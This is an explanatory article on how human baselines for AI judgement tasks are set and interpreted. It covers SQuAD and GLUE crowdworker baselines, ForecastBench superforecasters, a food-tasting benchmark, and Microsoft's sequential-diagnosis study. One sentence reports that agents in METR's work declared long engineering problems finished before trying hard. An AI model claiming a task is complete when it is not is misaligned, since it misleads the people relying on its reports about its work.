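# Human baselines for AI on judgement tasks: how they are set and what a score gap shows

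## What a human baseline is, and why judgement is hard to score

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on a test, used as a reference for an AI model's score on the same test. If a group of doctors picks the right next examination in 70 cases out of 100 and a model picks it in 75, the baseline is 70. For years, most baselines came from tests of reading, mathematics or programming that had an answer key. Researchers now also compute them for decisions, such as which experiment to run, which medical test to order or which research proposal to back. These decisions are harder to score than questions with an answer key, as an ordinary case shows.

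### Choosing a step and carrying it out

An investigator is trying to find out why a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) keeps crashing. She has the error logs and a list of recent changes. She could check the settings that last week's software upgrade altered, look for corrupted files in the training data, or replace a suspect machine. Choosing among these options is judgement, while writing the script, restarting the job and reading the results are execution. A person or a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

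In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a real incident of this kind. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave the company's model, Claude, access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while the company would normally expect it to take two or three days. The episode is good evidence about execution but weaker evidence about judgement, because testing settings one by one requires little skill in choosing their order when each check is quick. If each check took a day, the order would matter a great deal.

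Outcomes are an unreliable guide to whether the investigator chose well. Suppose the evidence so far makes it 70 per cent likely that the altered settings caused the crash, 10 per cent likely that corrupted data did, and 20 per cent likely that something else did. Each check takes an hour and finds the fault if it is there, so starting with the settings is the better decision. But in one case out of ten, a colleague who starts with the data finds the fault and she doesn't, and in two out of ten, neither finds it. Grading the two decisions by outcome would therefore rank them wrongly, or rate them equally, three times in ten.

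The most likely cause is also not always the one to check first. It can be better to start with a ten-minute check that has a one-in-five chance of success than with a five-hour check that has a three-in-five chance. If the second check is run only when the first fails, the average total time is 4.2 hours with the quick check first and 5.1 hours with it second. A grader who knew only the true cause could not judge which order was better.

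Judgement is also hard to score because the alternatives go untested. Once the investigator has found the fault, nobody checks how the search would have gone if she had started elsewhere. Graders can use expert opinion instead, but experts disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety research proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept only labels that they held with strong confidence, but estimated human agreement was still only 77 per cent. The model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

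### From a score to a capability

In a judgement task, graders score the quality of a choice made under uncertainty, not how well anyone carries it out. The crash investigation depends on a particular kind of judgement called the next-step decision, which is choosing what to do next in an investigation given only what is known so far.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests AI agents on 20 next-step decisions drawn from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, the agent receives the records available at the time, without the lab's interpretation, and must choose a next step. Its answer passes or fails each of 20 to 22 criteria tied to what the lab decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each passed about 41 per cent. That number is hard to interpret alone, because a competent biologist from another lab, given the same files,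 might pass 45 per cent of the criteria or 90. The agents would look strong in the first case and weak in the second.

Researchers compute a human baseline from the scores of baseliners, people they recruit to take the same test as the model. The score gap is the difference or the ratio between the model's score and that baseline.

Both scores depend on elicitation, the effort made to draw out a person's or model's best performance through prompts, tools, practice or pay. The agents that Reilly and colleagues tested seldom chose the right next experiment, though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. People can also fail to use what they know if they are hurried or badly paid.

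Most readers of a score want to learn about capability, which is what a model or a person can do across the whole range of situations that the test is supposed to represent. No test measures that directly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates performance, which is observed on a task, from competence, the underlying ability that researchers infer from it. That inference can overestimate or underestimate competence. A model might pick the right check for the crashing run because its training data included a public write-up of the same bug, or pick the wrong one because it had trouble with the format of the logs.

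### Three uses of a baseline

Researchers and forecasters use human baselines to compare successive models, to estimate the best attainable score, and to set a threshold for saying that a model could replace a person. An invented example helps to distinguish these uses. A test contains 100 crash investigations, each stopped at the point where somebody had to make a choice. Thirty engineers from outside the company take the test, with ten minutes per case, and make a good choice in 60 cases on average. Three successive models from one developer score 48, 57 and 66.

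The engineers' score of 60 works well as a yardstick for comparing models. The models gained 18 points and passed 60 somewhere between the second release and the third. The engineers were hurried and unfamiliar with the code, but that hardly matters as long as the cases and the marking stay the same for every model. Anthropic uses the word "yardstick" for the human choices in its test of next-step decisions. It drew the test from moments when a researcher had gone off course, and it warns that the comparison is not like for like.

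The 60 is a poor estimate of the best attainable score because it is an average, and the best of the thirty engineers may have reached 80. Test designers care about the attainable score because they need to know when a test has stopped being informative. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance on GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks, because models were improving fast and it was unclear how much higher their scores could go.

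The replacement threshold is far more demanding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which they place roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the best human researchers in the world with no AI. An employer can learn very little about that kind of choice from a lead of 66 to 60, though the same baseline works well as a yardstick. The employer's own engineers might score 85, because they know the code and have all afternoon. The test cases also came with the records already gathered, whereas on the job somebody has to notice that something is wrong and decide which records to pull. And an average doesn't show how serious the mistakes are. A model that chooses well 66 times but wipes the logs on three of the other occasions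 could be a worse investigator than a person who chooses well 60 times.

### Early claims of superhuman performance

Much of the confusion about human baselines dates from language benchmarks, where people used one number for all three purposes. In January 2018, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 on SQuAD, a Stanford test of questions about Wikipedia passages, while people scored 82.304. Fortune based its headline, *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), on that difference of 0.136 points.

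Full Fact reported in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) that the human score of 82.304 came from online workers who had about 24 seconds per question and earned about six cents an answer. Every answer was in the passage, so workers only had to pick out the right words. One vague question lowered the human score because one worker gave the home of the Scottish Parliament as "Edinburgh" and two others gave the Parliament building. Full Fact quotes Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, who explained that the human evaluation was meant to assess the quality of the dataset, not to show how well people can read.

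GLUE's human baseline also came from crowdworkers. Nangia and Bowman gave each worker brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five workers as the human answer. The average score was 87.1, which they called a conservative estimate. The best model scored 83.9 in late May 2019, and another had reached 88.4 by early July.

On one GLUE task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, the leading models beat the crowdworkers by more than 12 points on one of the two measures. But the models had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT, one of those models, on only 1,000 examples, it scored below the workers. Much of the lead on that task therefore came from learning the dataset's labelling conventions, which the workers' instructions did not convey.

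In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reported that models had passed "non-expert humans" on GLUE and offered a harder set of tasks. The best model initially trailed people by nearly 20 points on these tasks, according to VentureBeat, but by early January 2021 two models had overtaken them. Microsoft announced in a headline that its model DeBERTa "surpasses human performance" on the benchmark, without specifying there which humans it meant.

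Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, re-examined these comparisons task by task. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people had answered 100 questions while the models answered the full test set. On one yes-or-no task, those 100 were 3 per cent of the total. Pay was as low as $3.60 an hour, and some of the "correct" answers were wrong or ambiguous. They concluded that nobody had good grounds for calling the models superhuman, but that the evidence did not establish the opposite either. A model may well be better than people even if the human baseline is too weak to show it.

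The habit has continued since those benchmarks. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 baselines and found that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure performance differences reliably.

### Why attention has turned to research judgement

AI models have improved very quickly at executing tasks. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic says large gaps remain when its models have to choose the goals.

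Outside testing supports this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The tests included tasks that rely heavily on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments, and did this worse than people. Training probably explains part of these results. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, suits coding and mathematics because a computer can check the result. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

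This unevenness matters to anyone forecasting how fast AI could speed up its own development. If setting the direction takes up a fifth of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project still goes only five times faster. Any further gain has to come from the judgement itself, either because models take it over or because better choices reduce the number of experiments needed. Computing time is another limit, since experiments use scarce chips even when a model can write the code easily. Researchers call this judgement research taste, meaning skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) treats the experimental part of research taste as a multiplier on the computing time available for experiments, a form some forecasting models can use.

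People may now use a score gap on a judgement test to help predict the pace of AI progress, but the measurements behind it are new. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider research taste far less understood than the ability to execute research. They compared proposals written by AI agents with the work that researchers later published. The agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

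Anyone who computes a human baseline for such decisions has to choose which people to test, what conditions to give them, what reference standard to grade their decisions against, and what formula to use for the gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, calls for details of several of these choices, including the participants' number, qualifications and recruitment, and the resources they had during the test. A single choice can change the size of the gap. On the grammar task in GLUE, Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers scored 66.4 and the best model scored 65.4. Linguistics PhD students had earlier scored 71.3 on a sample from the same task, which would put the model almost 6 points behind instead of 1.

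## Which people set the baseline

A researcher could report either crowdworkers' or linguistics students' score on GLUE's grammar task as "human performance". To interpret the gap between a model's score and that baseline, a reader has to know whom the researchers wanted to measure, whom they were able to recruit, and how they reduced the group's results to one number.

### From a population to a sample

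The target population is the group that researchers want a baseline to describe. For the invented test of 100 crash investigations, that might be engineers who look after large training runs. Nobody has a complete list of such people, so the designers would have to recruit from an existing list, such as the membership of a professional association or the registered users of a freelancing site. Statisticians call that list the sampling frame, and an engineer who isn't on it has no chance of taking part.

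If the designers pick names from the frame at random, they can estimate how far the sample's average is likely to be from the average of everyone in the frame. Often, though, researchers use a convenience sample, made up of whoever is easiest to reach, such as colleagues, students or people who answer an advert. A convenience sample can still be useful, but making it bigger doesn't make it more representative. If mostly junior engineers answer the advert, recruiting 300 people instead of 30 just gives a more precise measurement of junior engineers. Low pay can also skew the sample, since a senior engineer is unlikely to give up an afternoon for $50.

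Recruiters use qualification checks before the test to confirm that a person belongs to the target population. They might ask for a CV or set a short exercise in reading error logs. Exclusion rules later remove some people's results, such as those of anyone who spent less than a minute on each case.

Qualification checks and exclusion rules can both change the baseline substantially. The thirty engineers in the invented test averaged 60. Suppose five of them rushed and averaged 35. Without those five, the other 25 average 65, and the lead of a model that scored 66 shrinks from six points to one. It is reasonable to exclude people because they didn't try, but not because they scored badly. Researchers can show that they excluded people for lack of effort by fixing the rule before anyone sees the scores. If only a third of applicants pass the log-reading exercise used as a qualification check,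 the baseline describes only engineers who can pass it. The designers may want such a baseline, but they should report that it is limited to this group.

### Crowdworkers, experts, staff and top performers

Crowdworkers are cheap and plentiful, and they suit tasks that most adults can do. On a task that needs training, their score mostly reflects their lack of training. Their score also depends on how carefully they work for the pay, which was a problem with early language benchmarks.

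For specialised decisions, researchers usually look for credentials such as a degree, a licence or a job title. These are easy to check, but they apply to a whole field, of which the test covers only a small part. A cardiologist is a qualified doctor but may not have diagnosed a rash in years, and somebody with a doctorate in machine learning may never have had to keep a training run going on thousands of chips. Two groups of experts with identical qualifications can therefore set quite different baselines. Recent experience of making the decision being tested is a better criterion, though it is harder to verify.

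A company can also use its own staff, as Anthropic did when it used its researchers' actual choices as the baseline for next-step decisions. Staff know the code and can see confidential records. But they are a convenience sample from one employer, and their scores may depend heavily on familiarity with the work. Some may have helped to write the test, or may know which result their employer would like.

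Another way to choose people is by their past results. This requires a long record of scored decisions, because luck affects any single contest. A person who comes first once among several hundred entrants was probably both skilled and lucky, and will tend to do less well the next time. Long records exist in chess and forecasting but hardly at all in research, where few people's choices of experiment are ever scored.

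### What published baselines leave out

Wei and colleagues drew on the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation, and on how psychologists, economists and political scientists measure differences between groups of people. They used this work to develop a framework with recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a human baseline. They turned the recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 published baselines.

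Wei and colleagues found that many of the studies tested too few people, or gave people and models tasks that only looked the same. Researchers can also use the checklist while planning a study, which is the better time because careful reporting cannot make up for recruiting too few people.

*HumanVQA* (2026) audits how much 101 benchmark reports disclose about human baselines. The reports cover benchmarks for models that work with images, all taken from one widely available testing toolkit. A language model located the relevant passages, and an author checked every entry against the source. Only 49 reports had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score. One report stated how long people had to answer and one gave the screen resolution, so in nearly every case a reader can't tell whether people could see the images properly.

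### Turning many scores into one

If five engineers score 30, 58, 62, 65 and 80 on a test, their mean is 59, their median is 62 and their best score is 80. A model that scores 61 is ahead of the mean, just behind the median and far behind the best. The mean is low because of one person, who may have misunderstood the instructions. The median is less sensitive to such a result, so it better describes a typical participant.

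*STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for a brief justification whenever the human score is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's. Without this, a developer could compare a model's best attempt with the average person's, or its average attempt with the best person's, and the reader might not notice.

Researchers can also pool people's answers before scoring them. If five people each make the right choice 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among them will be right about 84 per cent of the time. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Pooled scores, such as the human figures for GLUE, still measure the performance of a group rather than an individual.

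When the baseline is the best person's score, it tends to rise with the number of people the researchers recruit. If skill in a group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the better of two people picked at random will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the group's mean, where the standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores are spread. With three people the figure is 0.85, and with ten it is 1.54.

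If engineers' scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, the expected best score is 65.6 among two engineers, 68.5 among three, 75.4 among ten and 80.4 among thirty. A model that scores 66 would beat the expected best of two engineers but not of three. The claim that a model "beat the best human" therefore means little unless readers know how many humans were tested.

Part of the spread is also luck. If ten engineers were equally skilled and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would still be the same 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the engineer who got it would probably score near the average on a second test. Choosing the best person separately for each task raises the baseline further. TasteVal compares models with the best expert on each task, a standard few individuals could meet on all of the tasks. This makes sense for estimating what people can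 achieve, but it would be a poor way to predict how one ordinary hire would do.

### Forecasting against the public and against superforecasters

Forecasting is a judgement task with a clear result, because each event either happens or doesn't. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Some are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent this month. The rest are "market questions" from prediction markets and similar sites, where many people have already forecast the same event.

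The test has two human baselines. For the general public baseline, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through Facebook adverts and Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. Each person spent an hour on 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. "The public" here is a convenience sample of people who sign up for surveys or click on adverts.

The other group was 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts on a wide range of geopolitical questions. They also received 20 random questions each, but had nine days to answer them. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. An average of 49 members of the public and eight superforecasters answered each question. The researchers scored each group's median forecast.

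They used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The first round, in 2024, produced these averages:

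| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median forecast) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

Overall, the best model was level with the public and clearly behind the superforecasters. It did better than the public on dataset questions and worse on market questions. For each market question, it also had the crowd's current forecast. Without those forecasts, the best model scored 0.136 overall.

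The public's median forecast soon stopped being a difficult baseline for AI systems to beat, falling from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd by October 2025, according to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*. The superforecasters stayed ahead of the AI systems for longer. In March 2026 the organisers switched to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100 and constant forecasts of 50 per cent score 50. The superforecasters scored 70.6 and the two best AI systems 67.9.

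By July, the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions alone. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives the August market scores as 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters. The institute considers the overall results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. AI forecasters are well ahead of the public and about level with the superforecasters. In late 2025, whether AI or humans came out ahead depended on which of these groups was the baseline.

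Some people think even the superforecaster baseline is wrong, though they disagree about whether it is too high or too low. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* called it unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd, because the median is typically more accurate than the crowd's individual members. Suppose three people give an event chances of 90, 60 and 30 per cent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, an average of 0.22, but their median forecast scores 0.16, which is better. By this argument, models probably matched the typical individual superforecaster some time before they matched the group. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines forecasts from several models.

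Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, thinks ForecastBench's human baseline is too low. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the company normally puts at least 16 superforecasters on a question, about twice as many as ForecastBench had. In July, its *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone", whereas they do better in teams. The company has a commercial interest in a higher baseline, and "largely alone" does not fit well with the group stage in the original study. But a larger panel that had worked together throughout might well have done better.

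The complaint about the age of the baseline is harder to answer. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and haven't taken part since, so current models are answering different questions from the ones they answered. The organisers adjust the scores for question difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

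The adjustment also makes scores from different months hard to compare. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, though they made no new forecasts. Dominus attributes the fall to the conversion formula, which depends on how hard the current pool of questions is.

Market prices offer another human baseline, since they pool the views of everyone who trades. Dominus estimates that a forecaster who submitted the price displayed with each market question would have scored about 70.9 in August. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better. The superforecasters scored about five points higher than this baseline, and Cassi about six. Many systems that easily outrank the public may therefore add nothing to the market prices that people had already set.

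Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids an ageing baseline by recruiting people again each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. But when Wilson ranked people and bots individually, four of the ten professionals finished above all 274 bots in the tournament. The best-of-n effect should have favoured the bots, because a larger field has more chances to produce an exceptional score.

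In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and another contest, the Metaculus Cup. The summer team result supports "equal", but the individual ranking is a reason to be careful with "beat", at least if "top human" means the best few people and not the combined forecast of a selected group.

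### When one model equals two tasters

In forecasting, proven experts set the harder baseline, but for some judgements ordinary consumers' opinions are the ones that count. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict how closely plant-based foods resemble the animal products they imitate. For example, a model is given the ingredients, nutritional information and photographs of two vegetarian burgers and has to predict which one people will find more like beef. The benchmark has 935 such pairs, made from 215 products.

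The answers come from tasting panels of untrained consumers. At least 100 people rated each product, and the average ratings determine which product in a pair is the closer match. To compute a human baseline, Thomas and colleagues checked how often one panellist's ratings put a pair in the same order as the average of the other panellists' ratings. They left the panellist's own ratings out of that average so that no one was compared partly with themselves. The median panellist agreed with the rest of the panel on 65 per cent of pairs, a score of 0.650, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

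On the same pairs, the best model, which combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simpler statistical model trained on the ratings, scored 0.661. That was 1.1 points above the median panellist, well within the margin of error. A score of 1.0 isn't a realistic target, because individual tasters disagree so much that another group's average ratings would rank some products differently. Thomas and colleagues compared one half of the panel with the other and put the practical ceiling at about 0.825. On these pairs, the best model covered about half the distance from chance to that ceiling, and the median panellist slightly less.

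The researchers also describe the model as equal to about two panellists, because its score came closest to that of two panellists' pooled ratings. This doesn't mean it was twice as accurate as one panellist. Pooling more panellists' ratings improves accuracy because individual quirks start to cancel out, which moves the group's ranking closer to that of the full panel.

That figure somewhat overstates how well the model did against the panellists, because it uses the model's score of 0.683 on all 935 pairs, while the panellists' scores come only from pairs of products that the same person had tasted. On those pairs the model scored 0.661, which is closer to a single panellist's score.

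"Panellist" also has a narrow meaning here, since the tasters were consumers from two American cities who had passed a screening. There was no baseline for trained tasters or food scientists. Consumers are a sensible choice for predicting what shoppers will notice, but a manufacturer deciding whether to rely on the model would need to consider who tastes its products now. Thomas and colleagues note that many small brands ask three to five untrained people in-house, and they suggest the model as a cheap first screen for companies that can't afford a formal panel. If the in-house tasters are about as good as the consumers in the study, a group of three to five would probably still beat a model that matches two consumers.

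## The conditions under which people and models are compared

In ForecastBench, the superforecasters had nine days and could discuss their forecasts, while the public had to finish in an hour. These conditions probably explain some of the superforecasters' lead over the public, but how much is unknown because neither group was tested under the other's conditions.

People and models work under matched conditions when their information, tools, time and incentives are as similar as possible. These often can't be matched exactly, because a model can read a thousand pages of logs in minutes, doesn't get tired and has no use for a cash bonus. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences are part of the ability they want to measure, and which they should remove or at least report.

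### What researchers have to match

People and models need the same instructions, including what counts as a good answer. Suppose the graders in the invented test of 100 crash investigations favour the check with the shortest expected time to find the fault. An engineer who thinks they favour caution will lose marks for reasons largely unrelated to her judgement. METR (2026), in a survey of ways to measure model ability, recommends telling both people and agents the scoring rule and their budget, since anyone would plan a day's work differently from a week's. It is unclear how much these instructions change the scores.

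Practice is easy to overlook because a model's practice is done by its developers. They may spend weeks rewording a prompt and trying it on sample cases before the real test, while a human participant may not see the test format until the first scored case.

The information available to people and models includes the error logs given to both and any prior knowledge, such as familiarity with the company's code or a published account of the same crash.

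Researchers sometimes give people and models different tools, even though tools are simpler to compare. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) tested nine clinicians and an AI system on the same patient records from 110 cases of rare disease. The clinicians all worked under identical conditions and had to do without references, but the AI system combined a language model with GraphRAG, a technique for looking up relevant facts in a linked database.

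Time limits affect people and models differently. A ten-minute limit may force an engineer to guess, whereas a model could read every log twice in that time. Researchers can match spending instead of time, but then they have to price the engineer's time and the model's computing.

Effort also affects how both people and models score. People may need pay that depends on their score, and sessions short enough to keep them alert. Models can stop too soon. In METR's (2026) work on the "expenditure horizon", agents given a long engineering problem often declared it finished before trying very hard, so METR's software prompted them to continue.

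Unequal numbers of attempts can create a score gap where there is no difference in skill. Suppose an engineer and a model each have a 60 per cent chance of choosing well in any case. The engineer gets one attempt, while the model gets three independent attempts and succeeds if any of them is good. On average, the engineer will score 60 per cent and the model about 94 per cent.

Few studies can match every condition for people and models, so it is important to report the mismatches. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report any differences between the test they gave the model and the one they gave people.

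### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains that unequal conditions can mislead because they can lower performance without affecting competence, the underlying ability. The distinction comes from linguistics. For example, a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

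Psychologists use the distinction when they study minds that can't explain themselves. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall. They still drop their favourite toys, but this may be simply because their motor control is poor, not because they know nothing about gravity.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This result made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

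Firestone suggests that researchers can put human limits on machines, put machine limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. He illustrates the second approach with images that look like abstract patterns to people, but that image-recognition software confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The software had to choose a label from a fixed list. When Firestone and a colleague gave people a similar choice, the participants agreed with the software more often than chance, so some of the software's apparent strangeness had come from the answer format.

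Motivating people and models in ways that suit each makes more sense than giving both the same incentive. Psychologists reward rodents with water, children with stickers and adults with money. Similarly, a comparison can be fair when an engineer is offered a bonus and a model is prompted to keep going.

Firestone was mainly concerned with tests that make machines look less capable than they are. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* makes the related argument that critics often score machines against an inflated idea of human competence. But poor test conditions can hide human competence too. An engineer struggling with an unfamiliar interface may know which check to run and still choose the wrong one.

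What counts as an obstacle can depend on what the researcher is studying. Knowing which handbook to open and which specialist to ring is a skill that a test from memory doesn't measure. A researcher studying what doctors know would consider the handbook unwanted help, while one studying how well doctors diagnose patients would consider its removal an obstacle.

### Choosing medical tests step by step

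Microsoft compared doctors with AI systems on next-step decisions in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned each of 304 difficult cases, published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025, into a simulated consultation.

A doctor or model first reads a few sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and hasn't improved on antimicrobial drugs. They can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

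A language model called the Gatekeeper has the whole case file and releases a finding only when the participant asks for it. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work", so the participant has to name a particular test. It doesn't interpret results or give hints.

Participants in early trials often asked for tests that were not in the published case. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but participants could tell from this that they were off track. The researchers then changed the Gatekeeper so that it invented a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case, without saying that it was invented. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. They could check whether an invented result was plausible, but not whether the real patient would have had it.

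The researchers also counted costs, to discourage participants from ordering every test. They charged $300 for each visit, which could include several questions and ended when the participant ordered a test. Software matched each test to a standard billing code and took its price from a large American health system's 2023 list. The totals are rough and leave out the patient's discomfort and waiting time.

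For the human baseline, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They communicated with the Gatekeeper by text chat. On average, each doctor completed 36 of the 56 most recent cases and spent 11.8 minutes per case. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

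The plain models received only a short prompt. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks the panel's work. These were the main results, with MAI-DxO running on OpenAI's o3 model:

| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
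|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

o3 may have beaten the doctors partly by ordering more tests, since it spent over two and a half times as much as they did. But GPT-4o and the limited-budget version of MAI-DxO also beat the doctors, and both spent less. Even the most accurate doctor, at 41 per cent, did worse than GPT-4o.

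Two differences in test conditions do not explain the gap. The AI results cover all 304 cases and the doctors' results cover only the recent ones, but the AI systems tended to do better on the recent cases. The AI systems could also order several tests at once, while the doctors made one request at a time. When the researchers limited MAI-DxO to one request at a time on the 56 recent cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9 per cent and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991.

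### What the doctors had to do without

The lack of references is a more serious mismatch. The researchers told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, add that the doctors worked without colleagues or textbooks. Fortune's report on the study (2025) noted that this could have limited the doctors' performance, because they may normally have such help in a complex case. A generalist might also refer the patient to a specialist.

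Nori and colleagues give two reasons for the restrictions. The original cases are online, so a doctor with a search engine might have found the answer, and some search engines show AI-written summaries that could contain hints. They also wanted to measure the doctors' own diagnostic ability, which King and Nori call "raw human performance". They accept that the baseline is only a first approximation, and suggest that the accuracy gains may matter most for clinicians in remote or poorly resourced places.

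The worry about leaked answers is a good reason to ban open web searches but a much weaker reason to ban textbooks, since the researchers could have supplied a fixed library that didn't contain the cases. Measuring unaided ability is a reasonable aim, but the result then describes doctors working from memory. A language model without a search tool also works from memory, but it was trained on far more text than any doctor could read. A doctor with a good library could make up for some of that advantage.

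A later version of the study, which Microsoft's researchers published in Science in October 2026, compared MAI-DxO with doctors working with and without references. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), stated that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 per cent of the journal cases correctly, compared with 22 per cent for generalists without references and 36 per cent for doctors with textbooks and internet search.

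If the two groups of doctors were otherwise similar, references raised the doctors' score by 14 points and reduced the gap from 61 points to 47. The objection to the first study was sound, but the missing references explained less than a quarter of the gap. On a separate set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and doctors scored 47 per cent.

The objection about colleagues is unresolved. The Korean report cites a complaint by the technology site TechCrunch that the baseline came from internists and generalists, whereas hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues had also asked whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. A team would also be the natural comparison for the version of MAI-DxO that combines several panels.

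### How a budget can reverse a gap

In the 2025 medical study, MAI-DxO did better than the doctors at every level of spending. On other tasks, who does better depends on the budget. Suppose an engineer scores 40 on a set of crash investigations after one hour and 75 after eight, while a model scores 55 and 60. The model leads by 15 points after one hour and trails by 15 after eight. If each score rises by a fixed amount every time the hours double, the two are equal a little before three hours.

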